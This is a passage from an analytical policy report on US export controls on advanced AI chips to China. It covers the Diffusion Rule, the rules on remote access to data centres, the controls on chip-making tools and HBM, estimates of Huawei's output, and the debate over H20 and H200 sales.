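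The quotas had the advantage of limiting how many chips could leak through a country by any route, without requiring BIS to identify each dishonest buyer. But they also applied to many countries that had done nothing wrong. Of the European Union's 27 members, 17 were in the second tier, including Poland and Portugal, although goods move freely inside the union. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and from US partners and allies, and Hawkins reports that Trump's officials disliked the rule's complexity. In May 2025, BIS said the rule would have burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

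BIS announced on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the announcement itself counted as a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected little practical effect because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including its control on the parameters of advanced models.

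Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) finds that the administration meanwhile kept many of the Diffusion Rule's security conditions and customer checks, applying them deal by deal. Some Middle Eastern countries got access to more chips than the rule would have allowed, on condition that they met what the administration called "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

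### Could Chinese subsidiaries buy freely for a year?

The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also cast doubt on the headquarters test. The test was originally in section 744.23 of the EAR, but the Diffusion Rule moved it, for upper-tier chips, into section 742.6 as part of the worldwide licence requirement. Section 744.23 no longer covered those chips, and it was unclear how much of section 742.6 BIS still meant to enforce.

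"The floodgates have quietly opened", an anonymous memo dated 29 May 2026, argued that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had therefore been free for a year to buy the best American chips. The memo circulated quickly in Washington. Two days later, on a Sunday, the Bureau of Industry and Security said in new guidance that the 2023 requirement was still in force. The agency argued that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so its promise not to enforce that rule had never covered buyers with a Chinese parent company.

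Hawkins found that Trump's officials disagreed about whether there had been a gap in the licence requirement. A BIS official said that there had been none and that anyone who had shipped chips to Chinese firms without a licence had broken the law. Other officials and some export-control practitioners believed that the requirement had lapsed until that Sunday. The memo also claimed that BIS had confirmed the gap to one company in a written opinion that spring. The BIS official called this false, but said the agency was still checking its records for other written communications. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked BIS for all such letters and opinions.

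BIS's reading is defensible, and some companies shared it and kept applying for licences, for example to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. But the reading requires a fine distinction, because BIS was enforcing a requirement that existed only in the Diffusion Rule's text, while its November 2026 rule states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". A company that read the May 2025 announcement literally could have reached the opposite conclusion in good faith, which would make the company hard to prosecute.

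There is less evidence about actual sales. Freifeld and Potkin, who broke the story for Reuters, quoted one chip-industry source who said hundreds of thousands of chips had been exported. Asia Times later repeated the figure as "industry estimates", but it cited Reuters, so it is not a second source. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had "very likely" bought the chips at scale. Hawkins reported that it was unclear whether any such sales had taken place. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, pointed to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries are based. The region was also having a data-centre boom, so the surge alone does not show who received the chips.

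Nvidia could not have used the gap for its own shipments, because the government had sent Nvidia and AMD separate letters requiring licences for sales to Chinese customers anywhere. The doubt was about companies that build the chips into servers, the form in which most customers buy them. Nvidia said its partners had always acted as though no gap existed. On 17 June BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance covered both the chips and finished products containing them.

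The guidance did not require anyone to give up their chips. "Bona fide" data-centre operators, a term BIS did not define, could continue to use and service theirs until further notice. FDD criticised this reprieve and the lack of any new requirement for chip producers to check where their orders ended up.

### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia without owning a subsidiary abroad or any chips.

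BIS had long accepted that this was legal. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which held that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR. BIS confirmed the position in 2014. Few people then expected rented computers to matter much to national security, and the opinion simplified business for American cloud companies with foreign customers.

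Few of the rental deals are public. The best-known provider is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, Megaspeed supplied Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Asia Times reported that Chinese firms were also building their own capacity in Singapore and Malaysia after May 2025. The headquarters test applied to those firms if they bought restricted chips for their data centres, but not to Megaspeed's customers, who only rented.

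By the summer of 2026 the practice had become a diplomatic issue. Asia Times expected Trump and Xi to discuss at a September meeting whether Washington would keep letting Southeast Asian data centres offer Chinese firms cloud access to Nvidia's best chips. The House had passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access.

### The rule of November 2026

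The administration released the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November 2026, before the Senate acted. The rule took effect three days later. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

The rule uses "super intelligence", or "SI", where nearly everyone else says artificial intelligence. A footnote attributes this usage to an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The rule's "advanced SI semiconductors" are the familiar 3A090 chips, and its "SI models" are ordinary AI models, including those already in use.

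The new section 744.24 regulates chips by who will rent them. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country in group D:5, which includes Iran. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. The older opinion that renting is not an export therefore still partly holds, but the chips a data centre uses to serve large Chinese customers need a licence.

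The licence requirement can also arise after a data centre has installed its chips. Suppose a Japanese operator buys chips for local customers and a year later starts renting a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if someone else bought the chips. Morrison Foerster adds that the *de minimis* allowance does not apply, so a controlled American chip is still subject to the controls after a manufacturer has built it into a foreign server.

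Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to such companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to an operator that expects to replace its chips every few years.

Officials will review applications case by case. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social-media users, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security.

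The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS says these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent do not need this licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS warns that it may respond to governments that tolerate evasion by restricting imports from their countries, imposing new licence requirements on chips or downgrading their status under US export law.

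The same rule tightens the checks that chip factories make on their customers. It also restores the licence requirement for the countries that BIS had restricted before the Diffusion Rule.

The table applies the rule to six transactions. It assumes that no one involved is on the Entity List or plans a forbidden use.

| Transaction | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A university in Shenzhen buys H100s | Yes | Destination |
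| A Beijing company's subsidiary in Japan buys H100s | Yes | Headquarters of the ultimate parent |
| A Malaysian bank buys H100s for its own use in Malaysia | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five added countries |
| An American company buys H100s for its own use in Malaysia | No, but reporting requirements apply | Exclusion for American companies |
| A Japanese data centre buys 1,000 H100s to rent to an AI developer in Beijing | Yes | Section 744.24 |
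| A Japanese data centre buys 1,000 H100s to run product recommendations for a Chinese online shop | No | Recommender exemption |

### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 each. A newer chip reaches it sooner. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, does about 4,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 36,000:

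12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333

These servers usually hold eight chips, so the threshold is about 95 H100 servers or 42 B200 servers. Because BIS set the threshold in TPP, buyers can get the same total computing power as chips improve, but in fewer chips.

That amount is small next to what frontier developers use. With only 760 H100s, Meta would have needed about four years to train Llama 3.1. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s. With 760 H800s, which also add up to about 12,000,000 TPP, that training would take about five months. The threshold therefore seems low enough to prevent frontier training at a single rented site, but not the training of every capable model.

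An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a large cluster between two buildings, because the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Because that definition excludes unconnected sites, a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators. It would struggle to train one model across all five, because training needs fast links between the chips. Running a finished model for the public would be much easier, since each site can serve its own users.

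It is also unclear whose use counts towards the total. BIS's summary refers to computing power for "an entity" with a Chinese parent, while Morrison Foerster's account refers to companies in the plural. If an operator has ten Chinese customers who use 100 H100s each, their combined use is 15,800,000 TPP, which is over the threshold, but each customer alone is far below it. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up use to be key issues for industry to raise before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

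### Objections from industry and from supporters of stricter controls

Morrison Foerster also objects that BIS makes several contestable assertions about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese companies. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions has good reason to say it broke no law. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, since Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries already needed a licence to own the chips. That is a good argument for the policy, but it does little to settle whether past rentals were legal.

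The five-country requirement favours American companies over local ones. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers now has to apply and wait, while an American competitor in Malaysia can buy the same chips without a licence. BIS's argument about diversion explains why it wants to check sales to Malaysia, but it is a less convincing reason to treat these two buyers differently unless American companies are much easier to hold to account, which they may well be. Even then, the rule is unlikely to be popular in Malaysia.

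Congressional supporters of tighter controls mostly welcomed the rule. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, called the rule an important step. The rule also addresses part of FDD's complaint about the May guidance, because data centres and chip exporters must now look into their customers' direct and indirect ownership.

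Those checks will be hard to carry out. Data centre operators know who pays the bill, but that may be a shell company or a reseller. The recommender exemption adds another problem, because a customer can use the same chips to rank videos and train a language model on the same day. Some of the Chinese companies with the largest recommender systems, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, also develop advanced AI models. Unless operators can see what their customers are running, BIS will have to rely on those companies' own accounts of how they use the chips.

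## Limiting China's ability to make its own AI chips

The tests for buyers and renters do little about chips that Chinese companies design and make at home. If Huawei could make chips as good as the H100 in the same numbers, refusing to sell H100s would do China very little harm, though Nvidia would lose its Chinese customers. The United States therefore also tries to keep Chinese firms from making equivalent chips. It restricts the machines their factories can buy, help with running those machines, the orders Chinese firms can place with foreign factories, and the HBM they can import.

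### Controls on chip-making tools

BIS restricted chip-making tools in the same October 2022 rule as the chips. For logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory), it targeted factories using manufacturing processes of 16 or 14 nanometres and below. These figures are names for generations of process, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. According to SEMI (2026), the chip-equipment industry's association, BIS also limited the support Americans could give to certain Chinese factories. This affected machines China had already bought, because tools need calibration, spare parts and software updates for as long as they run.

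A Chinese factory that cannot buy an American tool may find a similar one elsewhere. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reduced the *de minimis* threshold to zero for some lithography machines, which gave it authority over a Dutch machine of this kind if it contained any controlled American part. BIS went further in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes two new foreign direct product rules. One covers foreign-made chip tools, and the other covers goods headed for organisations marked "footnote 5" on the Entity List, a label BIS uses for firms that support China's advanced chip production. BIS exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and some other countries, and relied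 on their governments to apply their own controls.

### What the Netherlands and Japan restrict

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship China an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, the kind that prints the finest patterns. Chinese factories instead buy ASML's deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use longer-wavelength light. The best of these are immersion machines, which keep a film of water between the lens and the silicon wafer to sharpen the image.

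The Dutch government began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September 2023 and for two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, a year later, according to the Chinese business report *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (Huxiu, 2026). Chinese factories that make older types of chip can still obtain some of these machines under licence. The restrictions don't cover ASML's simpler "dry" DUV machines. Huxiu reports that China already has about 343 ASML immersion machines. ASML expects about 20 percent of its sales this year to come from China, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

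Since July 2023, Japan has required licences to export 23 types of chip-making equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition and etching. The allies' control lists do not match exactly. For example, according to the research group Epoch AI, the American company Lam Research faces controls on selling China machines that etch the vertical holes used to connect stacked chips, but Japan's Tokyo Electron does not.

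A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would close such gaps. It would ban sales to China of immersion DUV machines and several other types of tool. It would also ban servicing, which it defines to include remote fault-finding, software updates and training. If the Netherlands and Japan did not adopt matching rules within 150 days, the United States would restrict their companies' exports itself. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April 2026, and Huxiu expected votes in mid-December on whether to attach it to the annual defence bill.

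The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that his government opposed the bill's reach outside the United States. He was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop it, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026). If the bill passes, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU. The Dutch also complain, according to Huxiu, that Washington wants its allies to give up tool sales while it lets American companies sell powerful AI chips to China.

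Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that other technicians could take over maintaining its machines, so a servicing ban would push China into building its own maintenance industry and the West would lose its influence for good. He is probably right that the threat can be used only once. But a ban could still do a good deal of damage, because a factory would lose output while it learned to make its own spare parts and write its own software updates.

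### Making advanced chips without EUV

A lithography machine's wavelength limits how fine a line it can print in one exposure:

smallest line width ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in good conditions. An immersion machine has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, so it can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. A standard EUV machine has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, so it can print lines about 12 nanometres wide. The densest wiring on a 7-nanometre chip has lines about 20 nanometres wide, which is too fine for a single immersion exposure.

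SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses multiple patterning to get around this. In the simplest version, the factory prints every second line, then shifts the pattern slightly and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. The tightest layers need further passes. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines too, so the method works. But each pass takes machine time and adds coating and etching. The patterns must also line up to within a few nanometres, because a small error ruins the circuits underneath.

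Defects hurt AI chips more than phone chips because AI chips are larger. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates how yield falls as dies get larger with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. SMIC does not publish its yields, but assuming that 70 percent of these dies work, the same defect rate would give a yield of 12 percent for a die of 800 square millimetres, about 18 percent for one of 665 and about 35 percent for one of 400. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used dies of 665 square millimetres. Its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of roughly 400 square millimetres, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller size.

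SMIC is also slow. An Ascend takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to packaged chip, against about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. SMIC's latest process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a phone chip made on N+3, which found that density had improved but the chip still used power much less efficiently than foreign rivals.

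### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

For a while Huawei avoided SMIC's limits by getting its dies from TSMC, although US rules had barred TSMC from making chips of Huawei's design since 2020. The House Select Committee on China says Huawei obtained millions of these dies in 2023 and 2024 through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that the committee calls a front company (*Moolenaar*, 2026). Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The supply ended after TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die in an Ascend chip in October 2024.

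Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies. That would be enough for up to 1.45 million Ascend 910C chips, which use two dies each. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's shipments of all Ascend chips at about 507,000 in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, a total of about 1.3 million. SMIC made some of the dies in those chips, but Huawei could have met most of its needs for those two years with dies from a factory that was barred from supplying it.

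BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due-diligence rule. Its presumption that a processor is a controlled AI chip covers logic chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. There were originally three ways around the presumption:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or treats the designer as "authorised" for the time being.
- The factory packages the chip itself and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
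- A packaging company on a BIS list does the packaging and confirms the count.

Packaging matters because a designer could otherwise order several small dies, each below the limit, and join them afterwards. The test would probably have caught the dies TSMC made for Sophgo. TSMC also used a 7-nanometre process for Nvidia's A100, which has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At the same density, an Ascend die of 665 square millimetres would have about 43 billion.

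The rule was in doubt for part of 2026 because, like the headquarters test, it relied on a licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. In a letter published in August, John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, asked BIS to confirm that TSMC and other factories still had to carry out the checks. He wrote that much of the industry already assumed they did.

BIS tightened the rule in November 2026. The two routes based on counting transistors are now closed to designers located or ultimately headquartered in a country in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five countries, such as Malaysia, that the same rule singles out for diversion risk. Those designers need approved or authorised status. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a Korean newspaper report, the aim is to stop Chinese-owned shell companies in Southeast Asia from splitting an AI chip into parts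 that each stay under the transistor limit. The change is also likely to hurt legitimate businesses, according to the report. Small designers without approval had been the main users of the closed routes, and six of the 24 packaging companies on the BIS list are Korean.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the application date to 31 December 2026 for designers who want approval. After that, a designer who has applied may keep authorised status for 180 days. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* notes that authorised designers also face extra checks and quarterly reporting.

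### High-bandwidth memory

Huawei also depended on foreign HBM, and Chinese firms expected the December 2024 controls on it. Epoch AI estimates that they bought about 13 million stacks in the few months before the controls took effect. A 910C uses eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so that was enough for about 1.6 million chips before packaging losses. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026.

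China's own supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes mainly from CXMT, its largest memory maker. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's H200. In October, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess 2026) put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30 percent. An HBM stack fails if any layer or connection in it fails, so if each layer of an eight-layer stack succeeds 85 percent of the time, only 27 percent of the stacks work.

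CXMT's decision to start production at such a low yield suggests that Chinese buyers are desperate for HBM. Huawei has adapted by splitting the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950DT has fast memory, while the 950PR probably uses a cheaper, slower type that CXMT can make in volume. Huawei sells the 950PR for reading the user's prompt, a stage of inference that depends more on processing power than on memory speed.

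### How much computing power China produces

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is the most detailed, with a median of 1.5 million Ascends. It adds up the number of chips that each source of memory could support. It then converts each type of chip into H100 equivalents by dividing its peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which makes the 950 equal to about half an H100. The table gives the breakdown, using a published speed of about 780 trillion operations a second at 16 bits for the 910C.

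| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100s per chip | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 23 million H100s. By that measure, Huawei's output would be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent within Epoch AI's ranges. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but on average each has less than a sixth of the computing power.

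Epoch AI calls the smuggled HBM part of its estimate "highly speculative". It looked at the monthly revenues of two Samsung distributors and treated any unusual rise as sales to China. Comparing chips by peak speed also probably overstates Huawei's performance, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Using that figure for the 910C lowers Huawei's total to about 800,000 H100 equivalents. Comparing by memory bandwidth would favor Huawei more, because its chips are closer to Nvidia's in bandwidth than in arithmetic speed.

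People familiar with Huawei's plans provided another estimate in 2025. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report, gave a target of 600,000 910Cs and as many as 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. The 910Cs alone would equal about 470,000 H100s. If Huawei used all the dies for 910Cs, the total would equal about 630,000 H100s, still below 3 percent of Nvidia's output. However, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Epoch AI, Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, the same as Epoch AI's median estimate.

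These figures leave out other Chinese designers. The best known, Cambricon, is targeting 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and competes with Huawei for wafers and HBM. If Huawei accounts for 80 percent of the AI computing power China produces, as Epoch AI assumes, the national total for 2026 is about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, or 5 percent of Nvidia's output.

### Whether wafers or memory are the limit

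Analysts disagree about what limits China's output of AI chips. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, blame the shortage of advanced wafers at SMIC. Epoch AI blames a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as does SemiAnalysis in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. SemiAnalysis conservatively forecast SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below as 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

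A rough calculation supports the view that memory limits Huawei's output more than wafer supply does. A standard wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a yield of 35 percent, 50 work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. To make the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei would need about 43,000 wafers a year, or 3,600 a month, which is 6 percent of SMIC's forecast capacity for 2026. At half that yield, it would need about 12 percent. But SMIC also makes phone processors and other chips on the same lines, so smaller AI designers may well have trouble getting wafers.

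If memory is the limit, China's output depends heavily on how fast CXMT improves. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, could make about 1 million H100 equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Across Epoch AI's range of estimates for that year, Nvidia makes at least 20 times as much as Huawei. Epoch AI also modeled a deliberately optimistic case for 2030, in which China's production of wafers for HBM grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

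Huawei may beat its published plans. It has since brought forward the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026). But an earlier launch will not add much computing power unless Huawei also has enough memory for the chips.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls have given China the reason, the money and the customers to build a chip industry it would otherwise have built more slowly. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argued similarly in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of competing tools.

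There is some evidence for this. In 2024 Beijing set up a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as large as the first two combined. Chinese chipmakers also have plenty of orders. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8 percent of it from China. Guaranteed customers also help Huawei improve its software, because Chinese developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to make their models run on Ascends, and Huawei learns from the problems they find.

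China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began before the US chip controls. The first national chip fund dates from 2014, and a 2015 industrial plan aimed for 70 percent self-sufficiency in core components and materials by 2025. American restrictions on two Chinese telecoms companies, ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, had probably added to the urgency before the AI controls began. Recent sales figures don't isolate the effect of the controls either. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times that of a year earlier, but *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive credited higher prices in a worldwide memory shortage as well as greater output. Beijing also creates demand for Chinese chips by discouraging purchases from Nvidia.

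More money and more customers have not made up for the missing tools. SMIC was selling a 7-nanometre chip in 2021, more than a year before the October 2022 rule, and its best process in mass production is still in the 7-nanometre class. TSMC went from 5 nanometres to 2 in about the same time. In Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, chips with foreign memory provide about 43 percent of the computing power, and Huawei's newest chips with Chinese HBM provide only 14 percent.

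Export controls do not cover much of the equipment for hybrid bonding, which joins stacked chips by their copper contacts. Chinese firms have been buying more of it from abroad, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own version in March 2026. Huawei plans to use the technique to stack two layers of processor circuits, which would fit more transistors in a given area without better lithography. It has already reported a 54 percent gain in density on a phone chip. Its first stacked Ascend AI chip is due in 2030, and making it will require bonding much larger and hotter dies at a reasonable yield.

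The critics' argument is therefore stronger against restricting chips alone than against restricting both chips and chipmaking tools. Chip restrictions give Chinese manufacturers customers, but they can supply fewer of them when tools are restricted too. That would change if China could produce its own EUV machines in quantity, which Epoch AI does not expect before 2030.

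## Deciding whether to refuse or allow sales to China

Because Chinese companies make so few AI chips, American licensing decisions can change China's supply of compute considerably. Since April 2025 the US government has stopped sales of the H20, allowed them again, and then allowed sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing power. But the Chinese government has kept its companies from buying most of the chips the US would allow them to buy.

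### The case for refusing

People who want to refuse sales care most about the American lead in compute. The controls on chip-making tools and HBM exist to keep China short of good AI chips, and a large shipment of H200s relieves that shortage directly.

A sale is also hard to reverse. Washington can refuse the next shipment, but it cannot take back chips already in a Chinese data centre, where they will work for years. If officials refuse a sale, they can still approve it later, though the customer may have switched to Huawei by then.

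Sales to China can also leave American buyers short of chips, because when TSMC's factories are full, it can't use the same wafer for both a Chinese order and an American one. In November 2025, Nvidia's managers said that the cloud companies were sold out and that memory and factory capacity were limiting supply, according to VectorShift's summary of their earnings call.

*The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

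### The case for selling, and the dependence argument

The simplest reason to allow sales is revenue. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has put the Chinese market for its data-centre chips at about $50 billion a year, some of which would pay for designing the next generation of chips. But Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and only 2 percent came from licensed sales to China. As long as a shortage of factory capacity limits how many chips Nvidia can supply, it can sell most of those China does not buy to other customers.

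Another argument for allowing sales is that they keep China dependent on American technology. Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips, and switching to Huawei's chips means rewriting code and finding new bugs. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia chips, they have little reason to switch. Huawei then loses both the sales and the customers who would have helped it improve its software, and the United States keeps a supply that it could threaten to cut off. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Huang argued that China should have access to earlier generations of American technology so that it stays dependent, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a similar reason for the H200 sales in an agency press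 release, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Selling H200s to China weakens Huawei now only if they replace Huawei chips. That is doubtful while Huawei can sell every chip it makes and a memory shortage limits how many it can make. Prices in China also suggest that buyers want far more chips than they can get. At the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) there, about three times the price a year before, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. In a market like that, buyers would use most H200s in addition to Huawei's chips. The argument that sales weaken Huawei is stronger over a longer period, because Huawei will eventually have more chips to sell and will need to win customers away from CUDA.

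China's dependence on US chips also gives Washington leverage only if Washington might cut off the supply, and each time it does, Chinese companies have more reason to stop relying on US suppliers. In 2025, for example, it cut off sales of the H20 without notice.

Nor does keeping Chinese developers on CUDA require selling them Nvidia's better chips. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. All of these cards run CUDA. (They may not be a harmless alternative, though. If the RTX Pro 5500 comes close to the TPP limit of 4,800 for such cards, 3 million of them would equal about 900,000 H100s in arithmetic, though slower links make such cards much worse for training large models.)

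### The H20, stopped and allowed again

A letter dated 9 April 2025 required Nvidia to have a licence to export the H20. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of the chips in the quarter that began in late January, and the requirement stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion that quarter. It first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but reduced this to $4.5 billion by reusing some of the materials.

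In July the administration promised to grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales. The arrangement was legally odd, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee for a licence application. At the end of August Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation to put the agreement into effect.

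Very little money was at stake in the end. In late July China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and the large orders the company expected never came. H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary. NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) gives total revenue for that quarter as $57 billion. A 15 percent share of those H20 sales would be $7.5 million.

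### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips and AMD its MI325X chips to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists benefits to American manufacturing and taxpayers among his reasons.

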